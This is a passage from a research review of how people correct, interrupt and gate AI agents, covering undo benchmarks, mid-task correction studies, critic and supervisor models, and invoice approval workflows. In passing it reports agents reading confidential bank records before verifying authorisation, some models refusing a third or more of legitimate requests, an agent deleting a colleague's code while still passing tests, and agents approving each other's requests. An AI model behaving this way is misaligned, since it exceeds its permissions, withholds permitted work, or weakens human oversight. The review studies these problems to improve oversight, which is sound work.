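This may be why the ratio predicted so little in the experiment. The damage from a late correction, measured as how far rollback scored below the agent that knew everything at the start, was 0.19 points at ρ = 1, 0.77 at 0.75, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. Corrections did more damage when some tools were costly, but adding more costly tools didn't increase it further, presumably because the agent had used only one by the time the correction arrived. These breakdowns need some caution because the paper's figures don't fully agree. For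 example, the method without rollback averaged 2.78 overall, which is also its lowest score at any of the four ratios.

During a run, a better guide would be how many of the hard-to-undo actions the agent has already taken contradict the correction. The ratio is available earlier, but it gives only a rough idea of what the agent could do.

### Knowing that there is something to undo

All of this assumes that the agent knows what it has done. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. In the main experiment, an action such as a payment went through, but the confirmation was lost and the agent saw an error. Retrying the payment could then charge the customer twice.

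Two small open models completed 83.54% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could do, they recovered from a lost confirmation 46.72% of the time. With simple retries, 53.33% of runs produced a duplicate effect. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in about 21% of cases with simple retries. Interrupting an agent could plausibly cause the same confusion. If Dana presses stop while a booking site is processing an order, the record may show a cancelled call even though the booking went through.

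The most effective remedy was to use tools whose servers could all detect repeated requests and avoid carrying them out twice. With these tools, the two commercial models recovered 97.24% of the time, with no duplicates. When the servers supported this for only some of the tasks, the models recovered 33.20% of the time.

Someone also has to notice the error. StreamBench sends its correction automatically at the right moment, so it tests how well an agent absorbs a correction but not whether a person would have made one. An action can become harder to undo before anyone notices the problem. For example, an airline might cancel a ticket for free on the first day, charge a fee until departure, and refund nothing after that, so the booking goes from roughly reversible to compensable to irreversible.

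An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters to notice mistakes in time. Suppose a wrong hotel booking would waste $500, cancelling it costs $40, and there is a 30% chance that someone spots the mistake in time. The option to cancel is then worth 0.3 × (500 − 40) = $138 on average. Making cancellation free raises this to $150, while doubling the chance of spotting the mistake in time raises it to $276.

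### Putting irreversible steps last

Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving irreversible steps until the end. Microsoft gives similar advice to engineers who build sagas. The steps that the system can compensate for come first, followed by a "pivot", the point of no return. The steps after the pivot are ones the system can safely repeat until they succeed, because it can no longer go back. In Omar's case, the agent would reserve the flight and the hotel before paying the non-refundable conference fee. An approval gate just before that payment would let Dana review the whole trip while she can still change all of it fairly cheaply.

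Atomix enforces this order in software. If an agent tries to send an email, Atomix tells the agent that the message is queued, and sends it only when the whole group of related steps is ready to become final. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which the work failed and the email should not have been sent. With compensation alone, 400 of the emails were sent. With Atomix, none were, and it still delivered every email in 500 trials where sending was right. But when the researchers deliberately misclassified the email, 300 of 500 were sent, so the disagreements over labels have practical consequences.

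Some irreversible steps can't be postponed until the end of a task. For example, an agent that emails a supplier for a quote needs the answer before it can continue.

### Adding cancellation routes

Developers can also specify how to undo each tool's action. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) let a tool's definition name the tool that compensates for it, such as "cancel_flight" for "book_flight". The software logs every call. If a step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, it runs the compensating tools itself instead of relying on the model to call them.

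In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent was then supposed to cancel the first two. Ordinary agents did this in none of three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover, while agents with the logging system did it in two of three. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed all three times. Three attempts are far too few to show how well any of these methods works, but the results suggest that a stronger model doesn't solve the problem.

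The system also assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a way to cancel the tool's action. This is wrong for email, because sending a message has an effect that can't be cancelled. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating unknown tools as irreversible is safer.

An attempt to undo an action can fail even when the way to undo it is clearly labelled. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is an operation in its own right, with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. An agent with permission to book but not to cancel can't undo a booking by cancelling it. A cancellation may also be hard to undo. If the agent cancels Omar's flight by mistake, someone else may have taken the seat before Dana can ask for it back.

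## Do agents make good use of corrections that arrive mid-task?

Even if an agent can undo everything it has done, a correction helps only if the agent acts on it. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens a map site, enters a starting point downtown and requests directions. Then the user writes that the trip starts at Randyland, a local art museum. The message is clear, and the agent only has to change one field in a form. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of this task. In one, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the other, it changed the field, had the site recalculate the route and gave the right answer.

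Much of the research on mid-task corrections uses web browsing tasks. Researchers can run private copies of websites and check the results automatically, and the sites record what the agent has done, such as which filters it has set. Ordinary users can also follow the work, so they should find it fairly easy to give good corrections.

### InterruptBench

Zou and colleagues built the test InterruptBench from 165 web tasks set in a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, a shop's content management system, and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as a flawed first request and a later message that repairs it. The later message adds a missing detail, revises a wrong one, or retracts an unnecessary requirement. Together, the request and the message mean the same as the original task, so the original answer key still applies.

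To time the message, the researchers first let the agent work on the flawed request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to 60% of that length, inserted the message and let the agent continue. Their main measure is a curve:

SR(k) = runs that reach the corrected goal within k actions after the message / all runs

When a mid-task correction added to the original request, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was about 50% after ten actions and 55% after thirty. Over the same span, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from roughly 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. The three open models ended at 30% or lower. Agents that hadn't succeeded after about ten actions rarely did so later.

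The researchers also compared each run with one in which the agent never received the message. A rescued run succeeded only with the message, and a broken run succeeded only without it:

| Model | Rescued | Broken | Succeeded both times | Failed both times | Extra output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 1 | 21 | 73 | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 4 | 18 | 88 | 671 |
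| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 3 | 11 | 99 | 1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35 | 5 | 14 | 111 | 186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 2 | 12 | 119 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27 | 5 | 9 | 124 | 89 |

The rescues are less impressive than they look, because without the message the agent lacked a detail it needed and could hardly succeed. The 73 runs that Opus failed even with the message are more informative, but it's unclear how many of those tasks were too hard. Runs in which the agent knew the full request from the start would help show this, but InterruptBench, unlike StreamBench, has none.

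The messages barely changed the number of actions, but they made the models write more. Haiku produced 44% more tokens, and nearly all of the extra tokens were in runs that failed both times.

Opus did about equally well with the other types of correction, succeeding in 54% of runs with revisions and 52% with retractions. Retractions caused Opus to fail six tasks it completed without them, and Mistral ten. Additions caused fewer such failures, but Opus had fewer successes to lose, completing 22 tasks without the addition compared with 50 without the retraction. Retractions also cut Opus's average number of actions from 20 to 12.

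Late corrections sometimes worked better than early ones. Opus succeeded 47% of the time when the correction came a fifth of the way through the task and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through, while Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42%. Timing may have mattered so little because the corrections didn't invalidate the agent's earlier progress. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models cope worse with late corrections, but their figures for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at three of the four points tested, which looks like a copying error.

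### Newer models still struggle

Opus 4.5 is now several generations old. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 181 web tasks. They object to InterruptBench's timing because agents take different routes, so 60% of the way through, one may have found nothing while another is almost done. In their test, the user's next message arrives when the agent reaches a stage that every successful run has to pass, such as seeing the first search results. Some messages are conditional. For example, a user who wanted a daytime flight might accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

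The models met every requirement in only 28% to 43% of tasks, with Opus 5.5 at 36.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol the lowest. These figures aren't comparable with InterruptBench's, because the average task has about seven requirements and missing one counts as failure. The agents' behaviour right after each message is more informative. All five models adjusted appropriately a little over two-thirds of the time, though this figure is approximate because one of the five models did the judging.

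Zhang and colleagues also found that agents did better when the software handled a change by rewriting the whole instruction to include it and leaving the browser as it was. Resetting the browser made the results worse, presumably because it threw away work that was still useful.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *SWE-Shift*, although their study covers coding. They save a run partway through and continue it twice, once undisturbed and once with a change to the task or its surroundings. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed runs and 25% of the changed ones, while the figures for Claude Fable 5.1 were 62% and 18%. Astra also scored 20 percentage points lower when the change came late than when it came early.

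Only three of the twelve kinds of change involve the user's goals or feedback. The rest, which include edited files and altered tools, aren't corrections from a user. The changed runs also had to pass additional checks, so some of the drop reflects a harder task. But those checks caught real problems. In one run, the agent deleted code that a colleague had just added and still passed all 39 original tests.

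More reasoning may not fix this. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) compared GPT 5.1 with and without reasoning on maths and database questions that changed during a conversation, and reported no meaningful improvement with reasoning. The paper tentatively suggests that models learn to use whatever is in their context, whereas a changed request requires them to ignore some of it.

### When a critic breaks good runs

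Bad corrections can be worse than none. Vasudev and colleagues tested this with a small language model, rather than a person, as the critic. It estimated a higher risk of failure for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded about 94% of the time. When the estimated risk exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The standard warning didn't explain what was wrong.

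The researchers ran the same tasks with and without the critic. For 100 factual questions and the agent model Qwen-3-8B, one set of runs came out like this:

| | Failed with critic | Succeeded with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Failed without critic | 35 | 7 (rescued) |
| Succeeded without critic | 11 (broken) | 47 |

The critic fixed 17% of the runs that would have failed and caused 19% of those that would have succeeded to fail. At those rates, intervening increases the number of correct answers only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 0.19 / (0.17 + 0.19) = 53% of the time. Qwen failed only 42% of the time, so it got four fewer answers right with the critic.

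The same critic had very different effects on other agents. On these questions, MiniMax-M2.1's score dropped from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on how the software intervened, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70% in the best case. The critic did help Qwen on simulated household tasks, raising its success rate from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%.

In every broken run, the agent would have answered correctly almost immediately if left alone. When asked which *Roseanne* star is in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately came up with the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic flagged this answer, so Qwen began searching. That led to another warning, and Qwen ran out of steps before giving a final answer. Adding the critic raised the share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer from 3% to 46%. Some of the harm therefore comes from the step limit, and barring the critic from intervening in the first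 two steps would probably prevent much of the harm.

Even a critic that stepped in only on runs that were going to fail would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better answer would have added 7 to 11. This favours reviewing finished work over steering, at least for questions where a second run costs little and a wrong answer has no side effects.

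These results don't show that a person's corrections would do as much harm. Someone who steps in usually knows something the agent doesn't, as in InterruptBench, where additions broke only one of the 22 runs that Opus would otherwise have completed. Automated corrections can also work if they address the right problem. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a system that monitors coding agents for problems such as repeating the same steps or departing from their plan. It rescued 244 runs and consistently broke fewer runs than competing methods did. About three-quarters of the rescues took more than one intervention.

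But longer explanations don't always work better. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with one that the agent's own model wrote for the situation, Qwen's score rose from 50% to 54%, still below the 57% it reached with no critic, and MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%.

### When people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent running in their browser. The researchers set ten of the tasks, and each person chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action it was about to take, and the user could let it go ahead, pause it or take over. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 runs. On the tasks the researchers set, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves, on average.

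People stepped in to fix mistakes, clarify what they wanted and help the agent with difficult pages. The agent might click the wrong button or repeat an action that hadn't worked, and it struggled with drop-down menus and captchas. Some users stopped it early because they feared it would make a mistake they couldn't undo. Others hadn't fully worked out their request in advance. Someone buying toothpaste might mention the brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one. Showing users partial work can therefore bring out preferences that a question at the start would have missed.

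The researchers sorted users into four groups by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether they handed control back:

- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users intervened often, usually late, and took turns with the agent.
- Collaborative users made brief, earlier corrections and then let the agent continue.
- Takeover users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.

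The four groups are a useful description, but the researchers chose the number of groups in advance, and 20 people aged 20 to 30 can't represent users in general.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the user would step in. An agent could use accurate predictions to choose when to ask and when to carry on. The researchers report that training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the untrained models got fewer than a quarter of the steps right. The best trained model was right on 85.3% of steps. A program that always predicted "no intervention" would score exactly the same, because people intervened on only about one step in seven.

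The best trained model caught 8 of the 37 interventions in the test data, and half of its alarms were false. With reasoning and two examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 21, but nearly four-fifths of its alarms were false. Neither model could replace a person watching the screen.

Even so, users liked the result. The researchers built a trained model into the browser agent so that it asked for help only when the model predicted the user would step in. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier version across six questions on things like effort, control and speed. The agent itself was the same, but only four of the sixteen had been in the original study, and nobody tried the two versions in random order. Since the model missed most interventions, users may have been happy mainly because the agent interrupted them less. They rated it 5.75 out of 7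 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions.

### Training agents to take corrections

Most search agents train on tasks whose goal never changes. In *STEERSEARCH*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that such agents often look up what the user has just asked for but then answer the earlier question. They call this answer-target anchoring. For example, an agent finds that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user then asks how many countries the team has played in. The agent finds the number but still replies with the team's name.

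The researchers address this by interrupting the agent during training. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. They split a complicated question into a series of smaller ones. The agent starts on the first, and after a random number of steps the software inserts the next. If the agent has already answered, the software deletes that answer but keeps the searches and reasoning. The agent earns a reward only if it answers the last question correctly, so it has to reuse what it has found while switching to each new question.

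Reinforcement learning with interruptions raised accuracy on a test with interruptions from 11.1% to 31.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 36.6% to 44.6% for the newer Qwen3-4B. The comparison models had the same initial training, but their reinforcement learning used only uninterrupted questions. Neither model got worse at ordinary questions. Giving the comparison models all the smaller questions at the start didn't close the gap, and neither did training them on the same questions without interruptions. The benefit therefore seems to come from practising the change of goal.

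The researchers also tried an extra reward based on the agent's reasoning after each interruption:

similarity to the updated request − similarity to the request before the interruption

A separate model measures how similar the texts are. This reward raised accuracy further, to 39.6% for the older model and 45.1% for the newer one.

Interruption training also helped when Thakur and colleagues used conversations written by people, which suggests that the models hadn't just learned the style of the artificial interruptions. But all the models were small, and the advantage shrank for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. The steering was also fairly undemanding, because the agents searched Wikipedia and had no bookings or files to correct, and the interruptions were follow-up questions, not complaints about mistakes.

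### Training a model to steer others

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) train a second model to supervise the working agent, which they leave unchanged. The supervisor first judges quickly whether stepping in now could change the outcome. If so, it reasons at length and writes an intervention. In one example of the problem it should fix, an agent finds the actress it needs in its first search and then searches for the same film three more times.

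To train the supervisor when and how to step in, the researchers take a point from an earlier run, try several interventions there and also let the agent continue alone. Suppose the agent scores 0.3 on average by itself, 0.7 after one intervention and 0.2 after another. Training then makes the first intervention more likely and the second less likely. The quick judgement is trained on the average size of the change, which is (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25 here, so a point where no intervention makes a difference gets a low priority. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a similar comparison of runs with and without intervention before anyone deploys a critic.

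On seven sets of factual questions, the agent scored 42.7 out of 100 by itself. An untrained supervisor raised this by 1.84 points and a trained one by 6.66, with about one intervention per task. Training the same model to plan the work in advance helped less (about 3 points), as did training it to check the work at the end (about 2). The trained supervisor also raised the scores of three agents it hadn't trained with by 6 to 16 points.

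In a team of five agents with different roles, an untrained supervisor lowered the score by 7.14 points when it stepped in at every handoff, while a trained supervisor raised it by 5.34. This fits the finding that interventions can easily break good runs, but it also suggests the damage is avoidable.

Some of the gain probably comes from the supervisor's own ability. In the main test, the supervisor was a newer and stronger model than the agent. The gain rose to 17.11 points when the supervisor intervened as often as possible, but at that rate it may have been doing a good part of the agent's reasoning. The results don't show whether a supervisor could steer an agent more capable than itself.

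### Do human corrections make better training data?

If corrections are good training material, agents might improve fastest in domains where people correct them often. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes turning people's interventions in coding into reusable skills so that an agent doesn't repeat the same mistakes, but it doesn't test whether this works.

The training gains above don't settle the question either, because neither study used records of people correcting an agent. Thakur and colleagues generated their interruptions artificially, and Shen and colleagues trained their supervisor on the outcomes of automated runs.

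The closest evidence comes from CowCorpus, where Guo and colleagues trained a separate model for each group of users who intervened, to predict their interventions. The model trained on 37 interventions by hands-on users predicted takeover users' behaviour better than the model trained on takeover users themselves, which had only 11. More corrections may therefore make better training data, but the numbers are tiny, both groups were browsing the web, and the models learned to predict interventions rather than to do the tasks better.

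A proper test would train the same model on equal amounts of work from two domains, one with many human corrections and one with few, then compare how well it performs and how well it uses new corrections. Even a large collection of corrections would be incomplete, because people can correct only the mistakes they notice. Web users easily spot a wrong brand or a missed price limit. In work that is harder to read, the records might leave out the mistakes that people most need help catching.

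## Why do business workflows have so many places to stop?

In the web experiments, the researchers or the software provided most of the points where a person could step in. Business workflows, such as paying invoices, ordering supplies and refunding customers, already had many such points before anyone used agents for them. Organisations created them to keep employees from stealing or making expensive mistakes, and those points remain when an agent takes over part of the work.

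### Where the stopping points come from

Some stopping points exist because different departments do different parts of a job. For example, one department orders laptops, the warehouse takes delivery and the accounts office pays. Work can pause each time it moves between departments, and whoever receives it can ask questions or send it back.

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person should control a transaction from beginning to end. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Segregation of Duties Handbook* warns about an employee who takes a customer's cash, fills in the deposit slip, walks it to the bank and balances the statement at the end of the month. That employee could steal money and hide the theft, and nobody else is likely to notice an honest mistake. The University of Iowa (2020) requires at least three different people to request, approve and receive a purchase, even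 in small departments.

Sign-off limits set how much each employee can approve. At Oscar Health, a US health insurer, a junior employee can approve an invoice of at most $1, a manager up to $100,000 and a vice president up to $1 million. Invoices above $2 million need approval from the chief accounting officer or the chief financial officer. If an invoice exceeds the responsible manager's limit, a more senior person has to approve it too. Columbia University's *Departmental Authorization Function* bans splitting a purchase into smaller ones to stay under a limit.

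Auditors also need to find out who decided what. The Oregon Accounting Manual's *Internal Control* (2026), a draft policy for state agencies, requires the head of an agency to delegate spending authority in writing and keep the records for audit. An approver's signature means, among other things, that the money is available and the expense is appropriate, and the approver may have to pay personally if the expense turns out to be inappropriate. To produce such a record, a workflow must have a definite moment when a named person decides, and that moment is also a natural checkpoint for an agent.

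Finally, many companies draw their processes as diagrams. In BPMN, a widely used notation, a human figure marks each task that a person does with the help of software. A program called a workflow engine can run the diagram directly. When it reaches a human task, it adds the task to somebody's list and waits. The company can give the neighbouring tasks to an agent and leave the human task where it is.

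### An invoice from order to payment

Suppose a public agency buys 100 laptops for $120,000 and uses an AI agent for the paperwork. The agency follows Oregon's payment rules and has adopted Oscar Health's approval limits, so both a manager and a senior manager must approve the invoice.

| Step | What a person sees | Who decides | How long it can wait | What becomes hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
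| Agent drafts the order | Supplier, items, price, budget | An approver other than the requester | Until staff need the laptops | Once the order is out, cancelling it may cost money |
| Laptops arrive | The boxes and the delivery note | A receiving clerk | A few days | Little, while the supplier takes returns |
| Agent reads the invoice | The scan next to the extracted details | An accounts clerk, if something looks odd | Days or weeks | Nothing |
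| Software compares order, delivery record and invoice | Any differences | An accounts clerk | Days or weeks | Nothing |
| Approval | The matched documents and the amount | Manager and senior manager | Until payment is due | Nothing until the payment goes out |
| Payment | A confirmation | Often nobody | Until payment is due | The payment itself: the commitment point |
| Later review | The full record | Someone outside the payments process | Weeks or months | The money has gone |

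Comparing the order, delivery record and invoice is called a three-way match. If the supplier bills for 120 laptops, the delivery record reveals the error before anyone has paid. The Oregon Accounting Manual recommends that each document come from a separate, unrelated unit, because a clerk who produced all three could make them agree. If an agent writes the order, fills in the delivery record from the supplier's email and then reads the invoice, the match may likewise only confirm the agent's own mistake.

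Payment deadlines leave plenty of time for these stops. Oregon's agencies have to pay most suppliers within 45 days, and the late charge is at most 8% a year. On a $120,000 payment, that is about $26 a day, so paying a week late would cost no more than $184. Agencies may not delay payments on purpose, but they can wait three days for a manager who is ill.

There are steps between the last human decision and the commitment point. In Oregon, agencies may let payment clerks treat the approval as the only authorisation they need. Everything after the approval can therefore run without another person reviewing it, so what the approvers see matters a lot.

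*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026), a software developer's guide, uses refunds to show how this can go wrong. The agent might write that it is refunding a customer because the item arrived damaged. That sounds reasonable, but it comes from the same model whose action the approver is supposed to check. Holloran recommends that ordinary code look up the order and display the facts. The approver can then reject a line such as "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" within a second.

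An approval gate before the payment can still come too late, because an agent can break the rules just by reading something. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested agents in pairs of simulated companies. The user's request was almost always the same in both, but only one company's records authorised it. In one example, an agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Before opening the confidential bank record, it should check that someone has verified the recipient. If it opens the verification and bank records together and then refuses the payment, it is right to refuse but has already seen bank details it wasn't allowed to see.

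An agent passed a pair only if it did the authorised work and caused no harm in the other company. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs. In the unauthorised companies, 78.3% of violations were reads that came too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered enough evidence. Two configurations of GPT 6.2 rarely read anything too early, but they refused 32% to 45% of legitimate requests.

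Zhao and Lin found a fairly simple remedy. On a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, they told four models which checks to make, but not what the checks would show. Success rates, which had ranged from 31% to 86% across the models, rose to between 97% and 100%. A company that hands such a job to an agent should write down that verification comes first, even though an experienced clerk may know this without being told.

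### How a workflow waits for days

While a manager thinks about an invoice, no model has to be running. The engine stores the state of the case in a database and shuts that piece of work down. *Agent-First Tool API* describes the sequence for one business system:

1. The agent requests an action that needs approval, such as a payment.
2. The software saves the name of the tool, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment.
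3. It sends a request to the approver and suspends the steps that depend on the answer. The agent learns that approval is pending and can work on something else.
4. If the approver agrees, the software loads the saved state and continues from exactly the same point. If not, the agent receives the approver's reasons.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) presents saved-state storage as part of the software that runs the tools, so developers don't have to build it for each agent. How well a workflow tolerates a pause depends on this storage as well as on the work. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) warns that without a saved state, a high-risk case can't be completed after an interruption, even if the supplier is willing to wait.

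Someone also has to decide what happens if the approver never answers. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, describe a template that requests approval through Slack or email before publishing AI-written content. It has separate routes for approval, rejection and time-out, and a request that times out goes to a manager.

### What can change during the wait

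Continuing from exactly the same point can cause problems because other things may have changed in the meantime. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent that is about to mark an invoice as paid, and identifies three ways an approved action can go wrong.

In the first, the company blocklists the supplier after the approval. The saved request is still correct in every detail, but nobody would approve it now. Computer security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a test of 66 tasks to study it in agents. Their three defences together reduced the vulnerabilities in the runs only from 12% to 8%. The approver's position can change too, so Holloran advises checking again, when the action runs, that this person is allowed to authorise it.

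In the second case, the action does more than anyone approved. For example, the database might automatically create a notification whenever an invoice changes to "paid". The call succeeds and a check of the invoice shows the right status, but the change has also created a notification.

In the third case, the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, and the agent pays again. The UndoBench experiments created this problem on purpose, and tools that detect repeated requests largely solved it. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent resuming after an interruption check what happened before it retries or repairs anything.

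Zhang and colleagues built a system, EffectMatch, to deal with all three. It ties each approval to the current state of the task and allows it to be used only once. If the supplier's status changes, the approval lapses. Where the database permits, EffectMatch then carries out the action provisionally, lists every change and compares the list with what the approver accepted:

approved: invoice 4711 changes from "pending" to "paid"
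observed: invoice 4711 changes from "pending" to "paid", plus one new notification

The lists differ, so EffectMatch undoes both changes and blocks the steps that depend on them. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect change the researchers introduced and let through every correct run.

This works best inside a company's own database. A bank won't carry out a payment provisionally so that an agent's software can inspect it. For such outside actions, EffectMatch can only halt the next steps if the result is wrong or unclear. The company also has to decide which changes should cancel an approval. It needs to include enough of them to keep the blocklisted supplier from being paid, but not so many that a new phone number for the supplier sends the invoice back to two managers.

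### What companies actually do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known field study. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common areas.

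Most of these agents take few steps before a person intervenes. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% reported about ten steps at most, and 47% reported fewer than five. (The paper gives the first limit both as "at most 10" and as fewer than 10.) Research prototypes and other experimental systems tended to run longer. The work could usually wait, since 66% of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background.

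In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance, often by adapting an existing business process. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval of medical treatment. It always looks up the coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order.

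These results fit the idea that agents inherit stopping points, but they don't prove that people steer well at them. The developers reported when a person intervenes, not how often this helped. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks and includes agents that write software. Pan and colleagues don't want readers to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is, and models have improved a lot since 2025.

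In a second study, Tang and colleagues found a very different pattern in 6,003 public templates for n8n, a program with which people build automated workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. Only 167 templates (2.78%) required human approval between the language model and an action in an outside service. In 68.32%, the model's output could reach such a service without that approval, although in most of these it first passed through some automatic logic or checks. Even among the templates that could reach an outside service, fewer than 4% required human approval.

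The two studies can both be right. A company that is responsible for its payments has reasons to keep a person involved, while someone who shares a template may leave it to each user to add an approver. The template count may also miss some human control. One template writes email replies and saves them as drafts for a person to send, but it contains no approval step. Still, the n8n figures suggest that building a workflow from scratch doesn't automatically produce stopping points, which mostly come from the organisation and have to be added to the workflow by someone.

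### Is this the easiest work to steer?

Business workflows already have more handoffs than most work, and they can often be paused with little trouble. Some of the documents involved, such as invoices, are also easy to read. These features make a good case that office work is the easiest to steer, but the case has several problems.

A workflow can stop for a person without letting that person steer it. Another template that Tang and colleagues studied reads invoices and asks a person about ambiguous ones. The reviewer can only accept the invoice as already paid, accept it as still owed, or file it away, and none of these choices corrects a misread amount. It would be better to let the reviewer send the work back with instructions. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) uses five possible outcomes for company reviews, including approval with conditions and a request for rework.

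Inherited sign-offs may also check only whether the work follows the rules, not whether it is any good. Canale tested AI agents on the legal, security, architecture and other reviews that a company might carry out before buying or building software, using 300 artificial projects. The three models passed between 74% and 95% of the reviews, but an ordinary rule-based program passed all 1,700 that it attempted. If a program without judgement can do a review perfectly, the review is checking compliance, and a project could satisfy every rule and still waste money.

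However, the program did so well partly because Canale supplied the rules and the facts in a form that a program can use. Real approvers are supposed to ask broader questions. The Oregon Accounting Manual suggests that they consider whether they would be comfortable seeing the transaction on the front page of the local newspaper. That question can't be reduced to a simple rule, though busy managers may not ask it.

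Even good reviewers often can't spot mistakes of judgement early. Pan and colleagues found that the agent that prepares insurance requests gets its real feedback through financial losses or delays for patients. Someone who reads its work can notice a missing document straight away, but may not learn for weeks that the argument for the treatment was too weak.

Some actions, such as settling a payment or emailing a customer, can't be undone at a later stop, as with Dana's dinner booking. And when people have hundreds of requests to approve each day, they may start approving them without reading them.

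Companies may also remove the handoffs to avoid waiting for people. *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) lists an 80% reduction in human intervention among its system's main achievements, along with a drop in processing time from minutes to seconds per invoice. Canale argues that companies can hand many reviews over to software entirely. But the total hours people work can go up if the cases left to them are the difficult ones and they also have to check and maintain the software.

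A company might instead replace the human approver with a second agent, keeping the handoff only as a formality. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when agents can approve each other's requests, the separation can become self-approval. Agents also aren't very reliable approvers. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments. The best model made the right decision in 80% of single approvals, but the best result for approvals with several stages was 40%. In the operational tasks, agents often failed to pass on what the next agent needed, such as the text of an article or the right file. Canale found a similar drop. The best model passed 95% of the individual reviews but got every review right in only 77% of projects, and the weakest did so in 25%.

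Neither experiment included a person who could correct the agents, so they don't show how much human checkpoints would help. They do suggest that agents still make mistakes for people to catch. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built office tasks from real workplace sessions, suggests the same. The best combination of model and harness scored only 0.663 on the 120 tasks audited by hand.

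### Placing gates by consequence

The natural reply to these objections is to follow the Singapore Consensus's advice and set intervention points by risk and reversibility, so that a company doesn't need a person at every inherited stop. Holloran suggests three levels of approval. An agent can read data and draft emails freely. For visible but correctable actions, it needs approval only in unusual cases, such as messages to new recipients or to many people at once. It always needs approval to move money, delete data or send anything irreversible outside the company. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, proposes similar levels and adds one for actions that no one may approve.

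Sign-off limits already work roughly like this, and the earlier test of when a checkpoint is worth having supports them. Suppose 2% of an agent's refunds are wrong and a review costs 60 cents of an employee's time. A perfect reviewer would save an average of 30 cents (0.02 × $15) on a $15 refund, which is less than the review costs, and $18 on a $900 refund. Under these assumptions, the company should review only refunds above $30, which goes further than Holloran's rule for money.

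But people can get around a fixed limit by keeping each request below it. A customer who learns that the agent automatically pays refunds under $30 can ask for ten of them. An agent might also split a payment without trying to evade the limit, because smaller payments go through faster. The software can enforce Columbia's ban on splitting by adding up all payments to the same recipient.

The dollar amount of an action can also be a poor measure of its consequences. Changing a supplier's bank details costs nothing, so a dollar limit would never stop it, but a wrong change sends every later payment to the wrong account. If the stopping points were based on consequences instead, the agent would stop before making the change, and an employee could call the supplier on a number the company already had. People approving the next invoice would probably see only the familiar name and the right amount,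 not the new bank details.

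## How do people steer coding agents, and when does it stop working?

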